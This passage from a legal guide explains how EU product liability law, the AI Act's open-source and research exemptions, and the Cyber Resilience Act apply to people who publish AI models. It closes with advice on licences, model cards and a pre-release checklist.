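If several businesses are liable for the same damage, Nadia can claim the full amount from any of them, but she can collect it only once. The business that pays can then seek contributions from the others (recourse). Section 15 of the German bill sets each party's share mainly by how much of the harm it caused. If the app firm has paid Nadia €200,000 and a court attributes 80% of the harm to the Munich company's training and 20% to the app firm, the app firm can recover €160,000 from the Munich company.

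Such a claim could ruin a small software company. Article 12(2) therefore allows an integrator to agree not to seek recourse from the maker of a defective software component, provided the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The Munich company's 30 employees are within the limit, but it must also count the staff and turnover of partner and linked companies, so a large investor could put it over the limit.

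German law may allow such waivers for larger companies too. The German government regards Article 12(2) as only clarifying existing law, because businesses are already free to give up claims against one another as long as the injured person loses nothing. On that view, even the "as is" clause in a model's licence might stop an integrator from seeking recourse. But a German court may strike out such a broad standard term, so a separate clause that names the recourse claim is much safer.

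A waiver protects the Munich company only against the app firm. If Nadia sues the Munich company first, it must pay her the full €200,000 and can then recover only the app firm's 20% share. To shift the whole cost, it also needs an indemnity, which is a promise by the app firm to reimburse it for what it pays injured users.

That promise is worth little if the app firm becomes insolvent. Nadia can still collect everything from the Munich company, which must then try to recover its money alongside the app firm's other creditors. The directive doesn't require either company to have product liability insurance, so a small supplier should ask its customer for proof of cover before signing a contract, and consider buying its own.

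Nadia's risk is greatest if the error was in the app's design, because then the Munich company owes her nothing. If the app firm is insolvent but had liability insurance, German insurance law gives her a preferential claim to the insurer's payment. If the firm had no insurance, she can't claim against the shop that sold her the app as long as the firm is known and based in the EU, because distributors are liable for manufacturers that nobody can identify but not for insolvent ones.

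Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate people in this position from existing or new schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require it. The German bill creates no such scheme. Nadia's health insurer would normally cover her treatment, but she could recover her lost earnings only if she proved that someone else, such as the lab, had been negligent.

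## Checking the open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

Nadia can sue only because she has been injured. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act impose duties that apply even if nobody has been hurt, and public authorities enforce them, so an "as is" clause has no effect on these duties. A publisher also can't transfer them to users by writing that users are responsible for complying with the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that some publishers on the model-hosting site Hugging Face write this.

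An open-source developer therefore needs an exemption in the law itself. The AI Act has one for AI systems, one for suppliers of components and two for general-purpose AI models. These models can do many tasks and become part of many systems. Each exemption removes only some duties, and the most capable models get no relief.

### AI systems and their components

A chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants is an AI system. A model on its own is only part of one. Article 2(12), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), takes systems released under free and open-source licences out of the Act, with three exceptions:

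- high-risk systems, which include systems for recruitment, education and other sensitive uses, and safety components of certain regulated products;
- systems for practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring;
- systems that fall under the transparency rules in Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators.

These exceptions leave very little for Article 2(12) to exempt. The Act imposes hardly any duties on the provider of a spam filter or a chess program, whatever its licence. The main duty is to support staff in learning about AI, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, has softened it.

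The omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaches them by releasing a system intended to generate such content. Releasing a system without reasonable safeguards is also a breach if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such content from it without significant technical changes.

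An open-source licence is no defence to these bans, although recital 12 makes the release strategy relevant to correcting misuse. A publisher can't update copies on other people's computers, so a regulator might expect less of it after release. The safeguards at release then matter more. If users can switch off a filter by deleting one line of code, a regulator could argue that the deletion isn't a significant technical change. Removing the harmful images from the training data would give the publisher a better defence.

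A volunteer may be outside the AI Act without needing an exemption, because placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, as it does under the Product Liability Directive. But the AI Act also covers putting a system into service, which means supplying it for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for one's own use. This definition doesn't mention commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an exam-grading program on a public repository can argue that it isn't on the market. That argument doesn't help if the hobbyist installs the program for a local school, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover exam grading because it is a high-risk use.

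Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the businesses that supply parts for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement. Without this exemption, the author of a popular library might have to negotiate with every medical device company that uses it.

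The exemption in Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models, so a company that publishes one under the Apache licence must make an agreement with anyone who builds it into a high-risk system, although it may not know who has downloaded the model. The better reading is that a small open-source model such as Lena's is still an exempt component, because legislators would have had no reason to exclude general-purpose models if the exemption covered no models at all. A regulator could argue otherwise, because the omnibus added "AI model" to the supplies that need an agreement but not to the exempt ones.

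A written notice does remove a duty in one situation. If a company uses someone else's chatbot to screen job applicants, it turns the chatbot into a high-risk system and becomes that system's provider. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to help the company with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

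### General-purpose models and the duties that remain

The AI Act defines general-purpose models by their range of abilities, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical test. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold is still not general-purpose if it does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

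The draft guidelines set a threshold of 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 were trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source general-purpose models from three duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

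| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into systems | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
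| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

The exemptions rest on the idea that an open release already tells others much of what the documentation would contain. It reveals little about the training data or about how the developer dealt with copyright, so those two duties remain. The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect the reservations by which rights holders opt out of text and data mining. The developer must also publish the training summary on the AI Office's template. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.)

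The AI Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, because releasing a model openly doesn't make its capabilities less dangerous. Another reason, given in Recital 112, is that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can't do either to copies that others have downloaded.

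A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 compute threshold, or within two weeks of when it can reasonably foresee reaching it. It may argue that its model does not belong in the category despite the compute. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

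### What the Commission accepts as open source

A developer has to meet conditions on the licence, on publication and on monetisation to use the exemptions for general-purpose models. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that:

- allow only non-commercial use or research;
- forbid redistribution;
- require a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
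- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

It allows a requirement to credit the author or to pass the model on under the same terms. It also allows identity checks before users download the model, if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the ban is proportionate and rests on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using a model to design chemical weapons would probably qualify. This permission departs from open-source tradition, since the Open Source Initiative's definition allows no restrictions on fields of use. Developers who rely on it to add safety terms also face a problem within the same guidelines. The permission is hard to reconcile with paragraph 80, which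 rules out all restrictions on use except those that secure attribution and the same licence terms.

The developer must publish the weights, information on the model's architecture and information on its use. The information on use includes the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and what others need to build it into a system. The developer can keep the training data and training code private. A model under the Apache licence can therefore count as open source under the AI Act even if a court would not accept it as such under the Product Liability Directive.

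Monetisation ends the exemption even if the licence is open. The Commission's examples go beyond charging a price. A developer loses the exemption if it:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses;
- makes users buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
- offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there;
- requires users' personal data for anything except the model's security.

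Selling optional support, plug-ins or a premium version doesn't count as monetisation as long as the free model stays fully usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of business, don't count either.

These criteria are easier for companies to meet than those in the Product Liability Directive. A company that gives a model away and makes its money from optional support can keep the AI Act exemption, although it would probably be strictly liable for the model's defects. This makes sense because the duties apply only to models placed on the market, which requires a commercial activity, so Articles 53(2) and 54(6) would be nearly useless if every commercial purpose ended the exemption. They mainly help businesses that release a model commercially without charging for it.

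The Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a company can't use them to defend itself against a claim from someone like Nadia. They don't bind courts on the AI Act either, since only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and a developer who follows a different reading should expect to defend it.

No revised version of the guidelines seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One passage in the existing version still describes a power to give codes of practice general validity, which the omnibus has removed.

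### Five releases

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. By this estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table applies the estimate to three invented models and also includes two systems.

| Release | Training compute in FLOP | Main duties |
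|---|---|---|
| University's text model, 1 billion parameters, Apache licence | 1.2 × 10^22 | None as a general-purpose model |
| Company's model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, Apache licence | 6.3 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Company's model, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, non-commercial licence | 7.2 × 10^23 | All ordinary duties for general-purpose models |
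| Company's open-source program that ranks job applicants | 10^21 | All high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Firm's open-source museum chatbot, built on the 70-billion-parameter model | 10^20 for further training | Telling visitors that it is AI and marking generated text |

The university's model is well below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it would reach only if it were trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Even then, the university could argue that it had published the model outside any commercial activity.

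For the systemic risk threshold, the company with the 70-billion-parameter model must include the compute it spent on generating private synthetic data, even for samples it discarded. If that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, and the company would lose its exemption and have to meet every duty in the first table. It could leave this compute out if the synthetic data were publicly accessible. Compute spent on evaluations doesn't count. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so a company that calculates 9 × 10^24 can't be sure it is below the threshold.

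The company may have chosen the non-commercial licence out of caution, but because that licence gives users fewer rights, the company must write both sets of documentation. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Switching to the Apache licence would remove these duties.

The program that ranks applicants is high-risk because it is used for recruitment, regardless of compute or licence. Its provider therefore needs a risk management system, suitable training data, technical documentation, logging and human oversight, among other things. A company that publishes only a small model, without the program around it, is not the provider of a high-risk system, so these duties fall on whoever builds the ranking program. A breach of these requirements can also help an injured person prove a defect in court.

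The firm behind the museum chatbot doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the guidelines that normally happens only if the further training takes more than a third of the original compute, here 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the firm used a tiny fraction of that. (The Product Liability Directive has no such threshold.)

Article 50 still applies to the chatbot, so the firm must tell visitors they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark the generated text in a machine-readable format. The Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A national authority supervises the firm, but the AI Office would do so if the model's developer also offered the chatbot.

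### Can researchers lose their exemption by publishing?

The AI Act also exempts research, whatever the licence. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that builds a program to rank job applicants, studies its biases and keeps it in-house can rely on Article 2(6).

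*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that publishing the program may change this. The paper points out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Offering a download, even a free one, can count as placing a system on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once that happens. A researcher who uploads code and a model with a paper could therefore lose both exemptions, although major machine learning conferences encourage such uploads. The open-source exemption wouldn't help, because the program is high-risk.

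Wernick and Meding argue that "commercial activity" must have a broad meaning in the AI Act, in reply to the objection that a scientist who uploads a program isn't engaged in one. Their reasons are that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety and names public authorities among possible providers. They also argue that a narrow reading would put many high-risk uses beyond the Act, because many of those uses are in public administration.

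This reply is unconvincing. A public authority that builds and uses its own system has put it into service, which requires no commercial activity. The Act therefore covers public administration even if "commercial" has its usual meaning. The Commission's reason for raising the compute threshold also suggests that the Commission doesn't see non-commercial research models as typical targets.

Researchers still have some reason for concern, because the Commission lists uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market and makes no exception there for academics. The risk seems low for a university group that publishes alone, but is much higher for a company laboratory or a project with an industrial partner, where it is hard to show that research was the sole purpose and a release is more likely to be commercial.

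Wernick and Meding suggest ways to reduce the risk. Researchers could publish only the weights, because high-risk duties apply to systems. They would have to leave out the online demonstration, since a model with a user interface is a system. Researchers could also state that the release is intended for scientific research, or restrict other uses in the licence. However, a general-purpose model restricted to research no longer counts as open source, so its provider loses the relief from documentation if the release turns out to be commercial.

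The two authors concede that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, but they worry that university lawyers will advise against publication as long as the law is unclear. They report that the Commission's omnibus proposal recognised the need for guidelines on both research exemptions. The regulation the EU adopted doesn't require any.

### What changed in 2026

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union attributed the delay to a lack of technical standards and national authorities.

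High-risk systems released before these dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same applies to later copies of an unchanged system, because only the date of the first copy counts. The Product Liability Directive leaves open whether later copies take the date of the first. Open-source projects may benefit less than others, since many release new versions every few weeks and any of these could contain a significant change.

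If a manufacturer built a model like Lena's into a robot mower as a safety component, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly, because mowers count as machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

The omnibus left the open-source exemptions in Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged, along with both research exemptions. Only Article 25(4) has new wording, and breaching it can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 25 is part of the postponed high-risk rules, so component suppliers have until at least December 2027 to prepare.

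The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall has limited effect on open weights because the publisher cannot remove copies that others have already downloaded.

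An open-source developer without a copyright policy or a training summary can therefore already be fined. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms. They don't have to retrain those models if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps.

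So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A small developer who has honestly tried to comply is more likely to receive questions than a fine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, when most of its rules start to apply, manufacturers will have to design their products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and provide security updates. The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Its recitals explain "commercial activity" differently from those of the Product Liability Directive. For example, the Act's recitals treat paid support as a sign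 of commercial activity if it brings in more than it costs.

A developer who publishes a model with the software to run it may have to check all three laws. The same feature of a release can have a different effect under each:

| Feature of the release | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, general-purpose models | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional paid support | Exemption probably lost if support is a real source of income | Exemption kept | Probably covered if support earns more than it costs |
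| Personal data required, but used only to improve compatibility | Exemption kept | Exemption lost | Not a sign of commercial activity |
| Licence that bans dangerous uses | Open-source status doubtful | Accepted if the ban is proportionate | Open-source status doubtful |
| Private training data and code | Open-source status uncertain | Accepted | Open-source status uncertain |

Legislators created the category of "open-source software steward" in response to the complaint that the commercial test didn't fit open-source foundations. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps those products viable. Lena can't be a steward because she is an individual. A foundation that maintains a widely used library for running AI models probably is one.

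Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. Article 24 requires them to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with the authorities on request. They don't have to certify that the software meets the Act's security requirements. An authority can order a steward to correct a breach but can't fine the steward.

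The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026. Suppose a company sells software containing the foundation's library, and attackers use a doctored model file to make the library run commands on customers' computers. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products released before September 2026.

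The foundation has to report such attacks only to the extent that it is involved in developing the library. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in to the server that stores the code. These duties rest on Article 24, which applies from 11 December 2027, so a steward can argue that it doesn't have to report until then. But the company's 24-hour deadline already applies, and the company will probably need the foundation's help to understand the flaw.

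## Choosing a licence and documents for a model release

The licence and documentation are the parts of a release that the publisher fully controls. Most publishers seem to choose the licence by habit. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had the Apache licence and 63 had the MIT licence. About a fifth came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and 15% had no explicit licence.

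The common licences have nearly the same disclaimers but differ in how much they let users do, which largely decides whether a release can count as open source in EU law.

| Licence | Words of the disclaimer | Free and open-source in EU law? | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | "as is" | Yes, if the author publishes enough of the source | Widest reuse | No say over later uses |
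| GPL version 3 | "as is", with the cost of repairs on the user | Yes, on the same condition | Changed versions stay open | Companies with private versions avoid it |
| OpenMDW-1.1, written for models | "as is", with no promise of accuracy | Probably, on the same condition | One text for weights, data and code | No court has tested it |
| RAIL family, Llama and Gemma terms | "as is" | Llama no, the others doubtful | A legal ground for objecting to misuse | Exemptions at risk |
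| Creative Commons non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | "as-is and as-available" | No | The publisher can still sell commercial rights | Exemptions lost |

### Permissive and copyleft licences

Apache 2.0 is a better choice than MIT for an author who worries about liability, because its liability exclusion names negligence. It also contains an express patent licence. However, its drafters had programs in mind. The disclaimer covers "the Work", which the licence defines as a work of authorship, and doesn't mention what a model generates. Chae and colleagues propose a revision that adds the model's outputs to the disclaimer and has users acknowledge that these may be false, biased or objectionable. The existing text already excludes damages from using the work, so the addition would mostly remove the argument that outputs aren't covered.

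The GPL is a copyleft licence, so changed versions must stay under the same terms. Training a model further probably produces a changed version, but it is unclear whether training a new model on its outputs does. An author who wants improvements to stay public may find that the GPL doesn't cover the most common ways of building on a model.

Choosing a licence doesn't ensure that users receive its disclaimer. Hugging Face lets publishers enter a label such as "apache-2.0" in a metadata field, and many do nothing more. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with an MIT, Apache or BSD label and found the full licence text in the files of only 4.2%. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub that used such models.

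The audit is mainly about copyright, but the missing text also matters for liability because it contains the disclaimer. A user who saw only the label can argue that nobody showed them an exclusion of liability. The publisher can answer that the label refers to a well-known document that anyone can look up. A court might accept this answer against a programmer but not against a consumer, and the publisher could avoid the dispute by uploading the licence text. However, fewer than 6% of the applications that used a properly documented model kept its notice.

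### A licence written for models

A model release usually contains weights, code, data and documentation, and different rights may apply to each. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, recommends open data licences for weights and datasets, and Creative Commons licences for documentation. A publisher who follows this advice needs to match each licence to the right files.

OpenMDW replaces separate licences for the parts of a model release with a single text. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May and announced that NVIDIA would use it for several model families. On 13 August the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it. In the submission, *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) explains that academic researchers had found it complicated to work out which licence belonged in which part of a release. He lists 19 NVIDIA models that already use the new version.

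The warranty disclaimer goes further than MIT's by also excluding any promise of "accuracy, or the absence of latent or other defects or errors". Excluding accuracy suits models, whose users are likely to complain about wrong answers, and excluding latent defects addresses the warranty against hidden defects that the American Law Institute proposed for software. The exclusion of liability is almost a copy of MIT's. It mentions "tort" but not negligence, so it has the same weakness in states that read exclusions strictly. A publisher therefore gets more protection against complaints about quality than against injury claims.

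OpenMDW also makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the material. This clause has mattered more since 31 July 2026, when a Munich court held that a model on German servers infringes copyright if it has memorised protected songs, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Courts disagree about this. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts an earlier Munich ruling with one from London's High Court, which held that weights don't contain copies of the training works. If a songwriter sues a German firm for hosting downloaded weights, the clause makes it harder for the firm to recover its loss from the model's publisher, but it doesn't prevent the songwriter from suing that publisher directly.

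The most disputed term ends all of a user's rights if the user sues anyone on the claim that the material infringes a patent or copyright. A user who sues over an injury keeps the licence. Richard, a participant in the *For Approval* discussion, gave the example of a programmer who finds that a model reproduces their code. If the programmer sued, they would lose the licence to the model and to any related code. Richard could not think of an approved licence with such a term.

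OpenMDW permits every use, so its terms should satisfy both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. But it covers whatever the publisher chooses to share, which may be only the weights. Publishers often share nothing more. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports a May 2026 survey of 68 models, 40 of which were not closed, and none of those 40 qualified as open-source AI. The status of weights-only releases under the directive remains uncertain.

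### Forbidding dangerous uses

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let anyone use, change and share a model, but forbid a list of harmful uses and require redistributors to pass the list on. Meta's Llama terms and Google's Gemma terms are similar. The RAIL disclaimer follows Apache's wording, while Meta and Google extend theirs to the model's outputs.

Such a ban shows users what the publisher considers dangerous and gives the publisher a reason to withdraw permission. Under the Llama 4 policy, for example, a violation can end the licence. However, a ban conflicts with the idea of open source. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), a position paper on licences with such clauses, acknowledges that they contradict the freedoms of free software.

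In EU law, a publisher who forbids dangerous uses may lose an open-source exemption. The Commission accepts proportionate safety bans under the AI Act, so a licence that forbids only the design of chemical weapons might still qualify. Existing licences forbid much more. Stable Diffusion's RAIL licence restricts medical and legal uses, and a broad medical ban would exclude even a hospital that had tested the model thoroughly. Gemma's policy forbids sexually explicit content, which is hard to describe as a significant risk to public safety. Llama's terms don't qualify because they limit the number of users. Under the Product Liability Directive, a publisher risks losing the exemption even with a narrow ban.

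How much a publisher loses depends on who they are:

- A company that publishes weights to promote a paid service is probably strictly liable for defects whatever its licence, so a ban costs it nothing under the Product Liability Directive. It may have to write the technical documentation that the AI Act otherwise spares it.
- A university or foundation has more to lose, because the directive's assurances for non-profits apply only to open-source software.
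- A hobbyist like Lena loses little, since a release with no commercial activity is outside the directive under any licence.
- The developer of a model with systemic risk has no AI Act exemption to lose.

The conflict is therefore weakest for the most capable models, where a ban on dangerous uses has the strongest justification.

There are also reasons to doubt that bans prevent much harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a licence restriction doesn't physically prevent misuse once anyone can download the model. Many users may not know about the restriction either. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences with use restrictions passed from model to application in only 4.2% of the cases compared, against 39% for copyleft licences. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing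 model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its restrictive one. The study tracked labels, not behaviour, so it doesn't show that anyone used StarCoder for a forbidden purpose. But a developer who builds on one of those 314 applications would not find the ban in its licence.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that legislators should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the latter by statute. They concede that this leaves model creators with fewer tools against misuse. Their proposal would clearly benefit injured people and the public, because a statute binds users who never saw the licence.

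Some publishers combine an open-source licence with a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, most of which have the Apache licence. According to Chae and colleagues, the Apache licence doesn't allow for such a list, because it grants broad permission and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. The list is also missing from the Qwen model cards (the descriptions on the models' download pages). Such a list probably doesn't bind users, but an opponent could cite it to argue that the release isn't open source.

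A publisher who wants to keep an exemption can instead describe the dangers in the documentation, as Lena could by warning about crouching people. A warning doesn't restrict use, so it doesn't put the exemption at risk, but it won't stop someone who intends harm. To prevent deliberate misuse, the publisher has to leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict access to the weights or withhold them. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that safeguards trained into an open model are easy to remove, in one experiment by deleting 3% of the weights.

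A publisher who chooses a non-commercial licence loses the same exemptions, and the licence does less for safety because a hobbyist can misuse a model as easily as a company can. Such a licence makes sense for a publisher who wants to sell commercial rights later. Users also overlook these restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found the non-commercial model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct in an application that declared no licence, so a business would find no warning there against using it.

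### Why doubt about copyright weakens the disclaimer

Copyright may well not protect model weights, and if it doesn't, people can copy and change them without accepting the licence or its disclaimer. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent but think protection unlikely, because copyright requires a human author. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, gives a different reason: weights are functional, and US copyright law protects expression but not systems and methods. A developer could reply that people chose the data, architecture and training settings. Those choices shape the weights, but nobody writes the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley also conclude that creators probably don't own their weights, and that they often have no valid contract with the person they would want to sue.

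Without copyright or a contract, the disclaimer is only a notice, which is a weaker defence than an agreed exclusion of liability.

OpenMDW only partly solves this problem. It grants rights under patent, database and trade secret law as well as copyright, and users accept it by "exercising rights granted to you under this agreement". If the publisher holds none of these rights in the weights, a user has no such rights to exercise. Trade secret law is of little use once the publisher has posted the weights publicly. The code in a release is more likely to have copyright protection, but Henderson and Lemley note that it is usually simple to write new software to run the weights.

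A tick box is a better solution. Omar ticked one on Lena's page to get a file she could have withheld, and that exchange can form a contract even if nobody owns the weights. The contract doesn't bind anyone who gets the file from Omar, so the protection is weaker for copies on other sites.

American courts might refuse to enforce some contracts covering model weights because federal copyright law overrides them. The risk is greater for bans on copying or competing than for disclaimers. McCabe asks courts to be cautious about contracts that give a company exclusive control over what copyright law leaves free for anyone to use. A disclaimer gives the publisher no control over what others do with the model, so it should be easier to defend.

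Doubt about whether copyright protects model weights could even affect the AI Act exemption, because the Commission's guidelines describe open-source licensing as a practice that uses copyright. Read literally, that description could exclude any model whose weights aren't protected by copyright. The Commission is unlikely to take that view, because its guidelines treat openly licensed weights as the normal case.

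### What publishers write about the AI Act

Many publishers leave the AI Act out of their documentation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, at the University of Passau, collected the public models, datasets and applications that users had created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a repository, as well as the site's discussions and records of changes, for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two people labelled each match independently, agreed in 96% of cases and settled the rest together.

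Only 1,394 cards, about 0.03%, actually mentioned the Act. This doesn't prove that publishers are breaking the law, because most uploads are probably too small or too specialised for the duties on general-purpose models to apply, and a publisher can comply without naming the Act. The researchers also left out cards in languages other than English and repositories with restricted access.

In 1,129 of the 1,394 cards, the publisher claimed to comply, classified the model's risk or said who was responsible, often in a sentence or two. Publishers mostly addressed who was responsible and seldom explained how they had met a particular duty. A regulator can't check such a statement, and a business that builds on the model can't use it to meet its own duties.

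Nine cards claimed that all or part of the Act didn't apply. One publisher argued that its model wasn't general-purpose because training had taken less than 10^23 operations, and attributed that threshold to the Act. The threshold comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says a model below it may still be general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that isn't general-purpose can still become part of a high-risk system. Another publisher pointed out that no authority could yet certify conformity with the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models don't depend on a certificate.

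Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers are silent because they rely on the open-source exemption, but doubt that all of these publishers qualify. They cite earlier studies, most of which predate the duties. Liang and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found no licence for more than 70% of the datasets they audited on Hugging Face and GitHub. Stalnaker and colleagues (2026) found a machine-readable licence for only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets.

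The Passau team's own count is somewhat higher, at 66.4% of models with a card, but they checked only that the file existed. A model without a licence is in the worst position, since it has no disclaimer and no basis for claiming any open-source exemption.

### A procedure for a release

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by working through six items before uploading anything.

1. **Licence.** Use Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW-1.1 unless there is a specific reason to restrict use, and upload the full text with a copyright notice. If the site allows it, add a tick box that collects no personal data. This prevents the mistake of relying on a disclaimer that users never saw or accepted.

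2. **Model card.** Report test results together with the test conditions, and describe known failures precisely. "May produce harmful content" tells users almost nothing, whereas "missed 9 of 100 cyclists at night" tells them when to be careful. Anyone who has trained an existing model further should repeat the tests, because the old results may no longer hold. A careful card prevents two mistakes: making a promise that overrides the disclaimer, and concealing a fault that the publisher knew about.

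3. **Training-data summary.** The provider of a general-purpose model must use the AI Office's template. For a smaller model, a list of the datasets and their licences is enough. This prevents the publisher from promising rights that the data's owners never gave. Jewitt, Li and colleagues describe a popular language model with an Apache label and 21 declared training datasets. Nine of the datasets had no declared licence, and three required derived works to keep the same terms. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data at all.

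4. **Intended use.** State what the model is for and which uses it is unfit for. If it is a complete AI system, add the statement under Article 25(2) that nobody may turn it into a high-risk one. Check that the wording doesn't conflict with the licence. A specific description prevents the mistake of writing only that users are responsible for complying with the law.

5. **Funding and data collection.** Record who paid for the work, what the release earns and which personal data the download page or software collects. Repeat the check whenever a sponsor, a paid edition or a sign-up form is added. This prevents a project from becoming commercial without its maintainers noticing, and gives them evidence if they have to prove that it wasn't.

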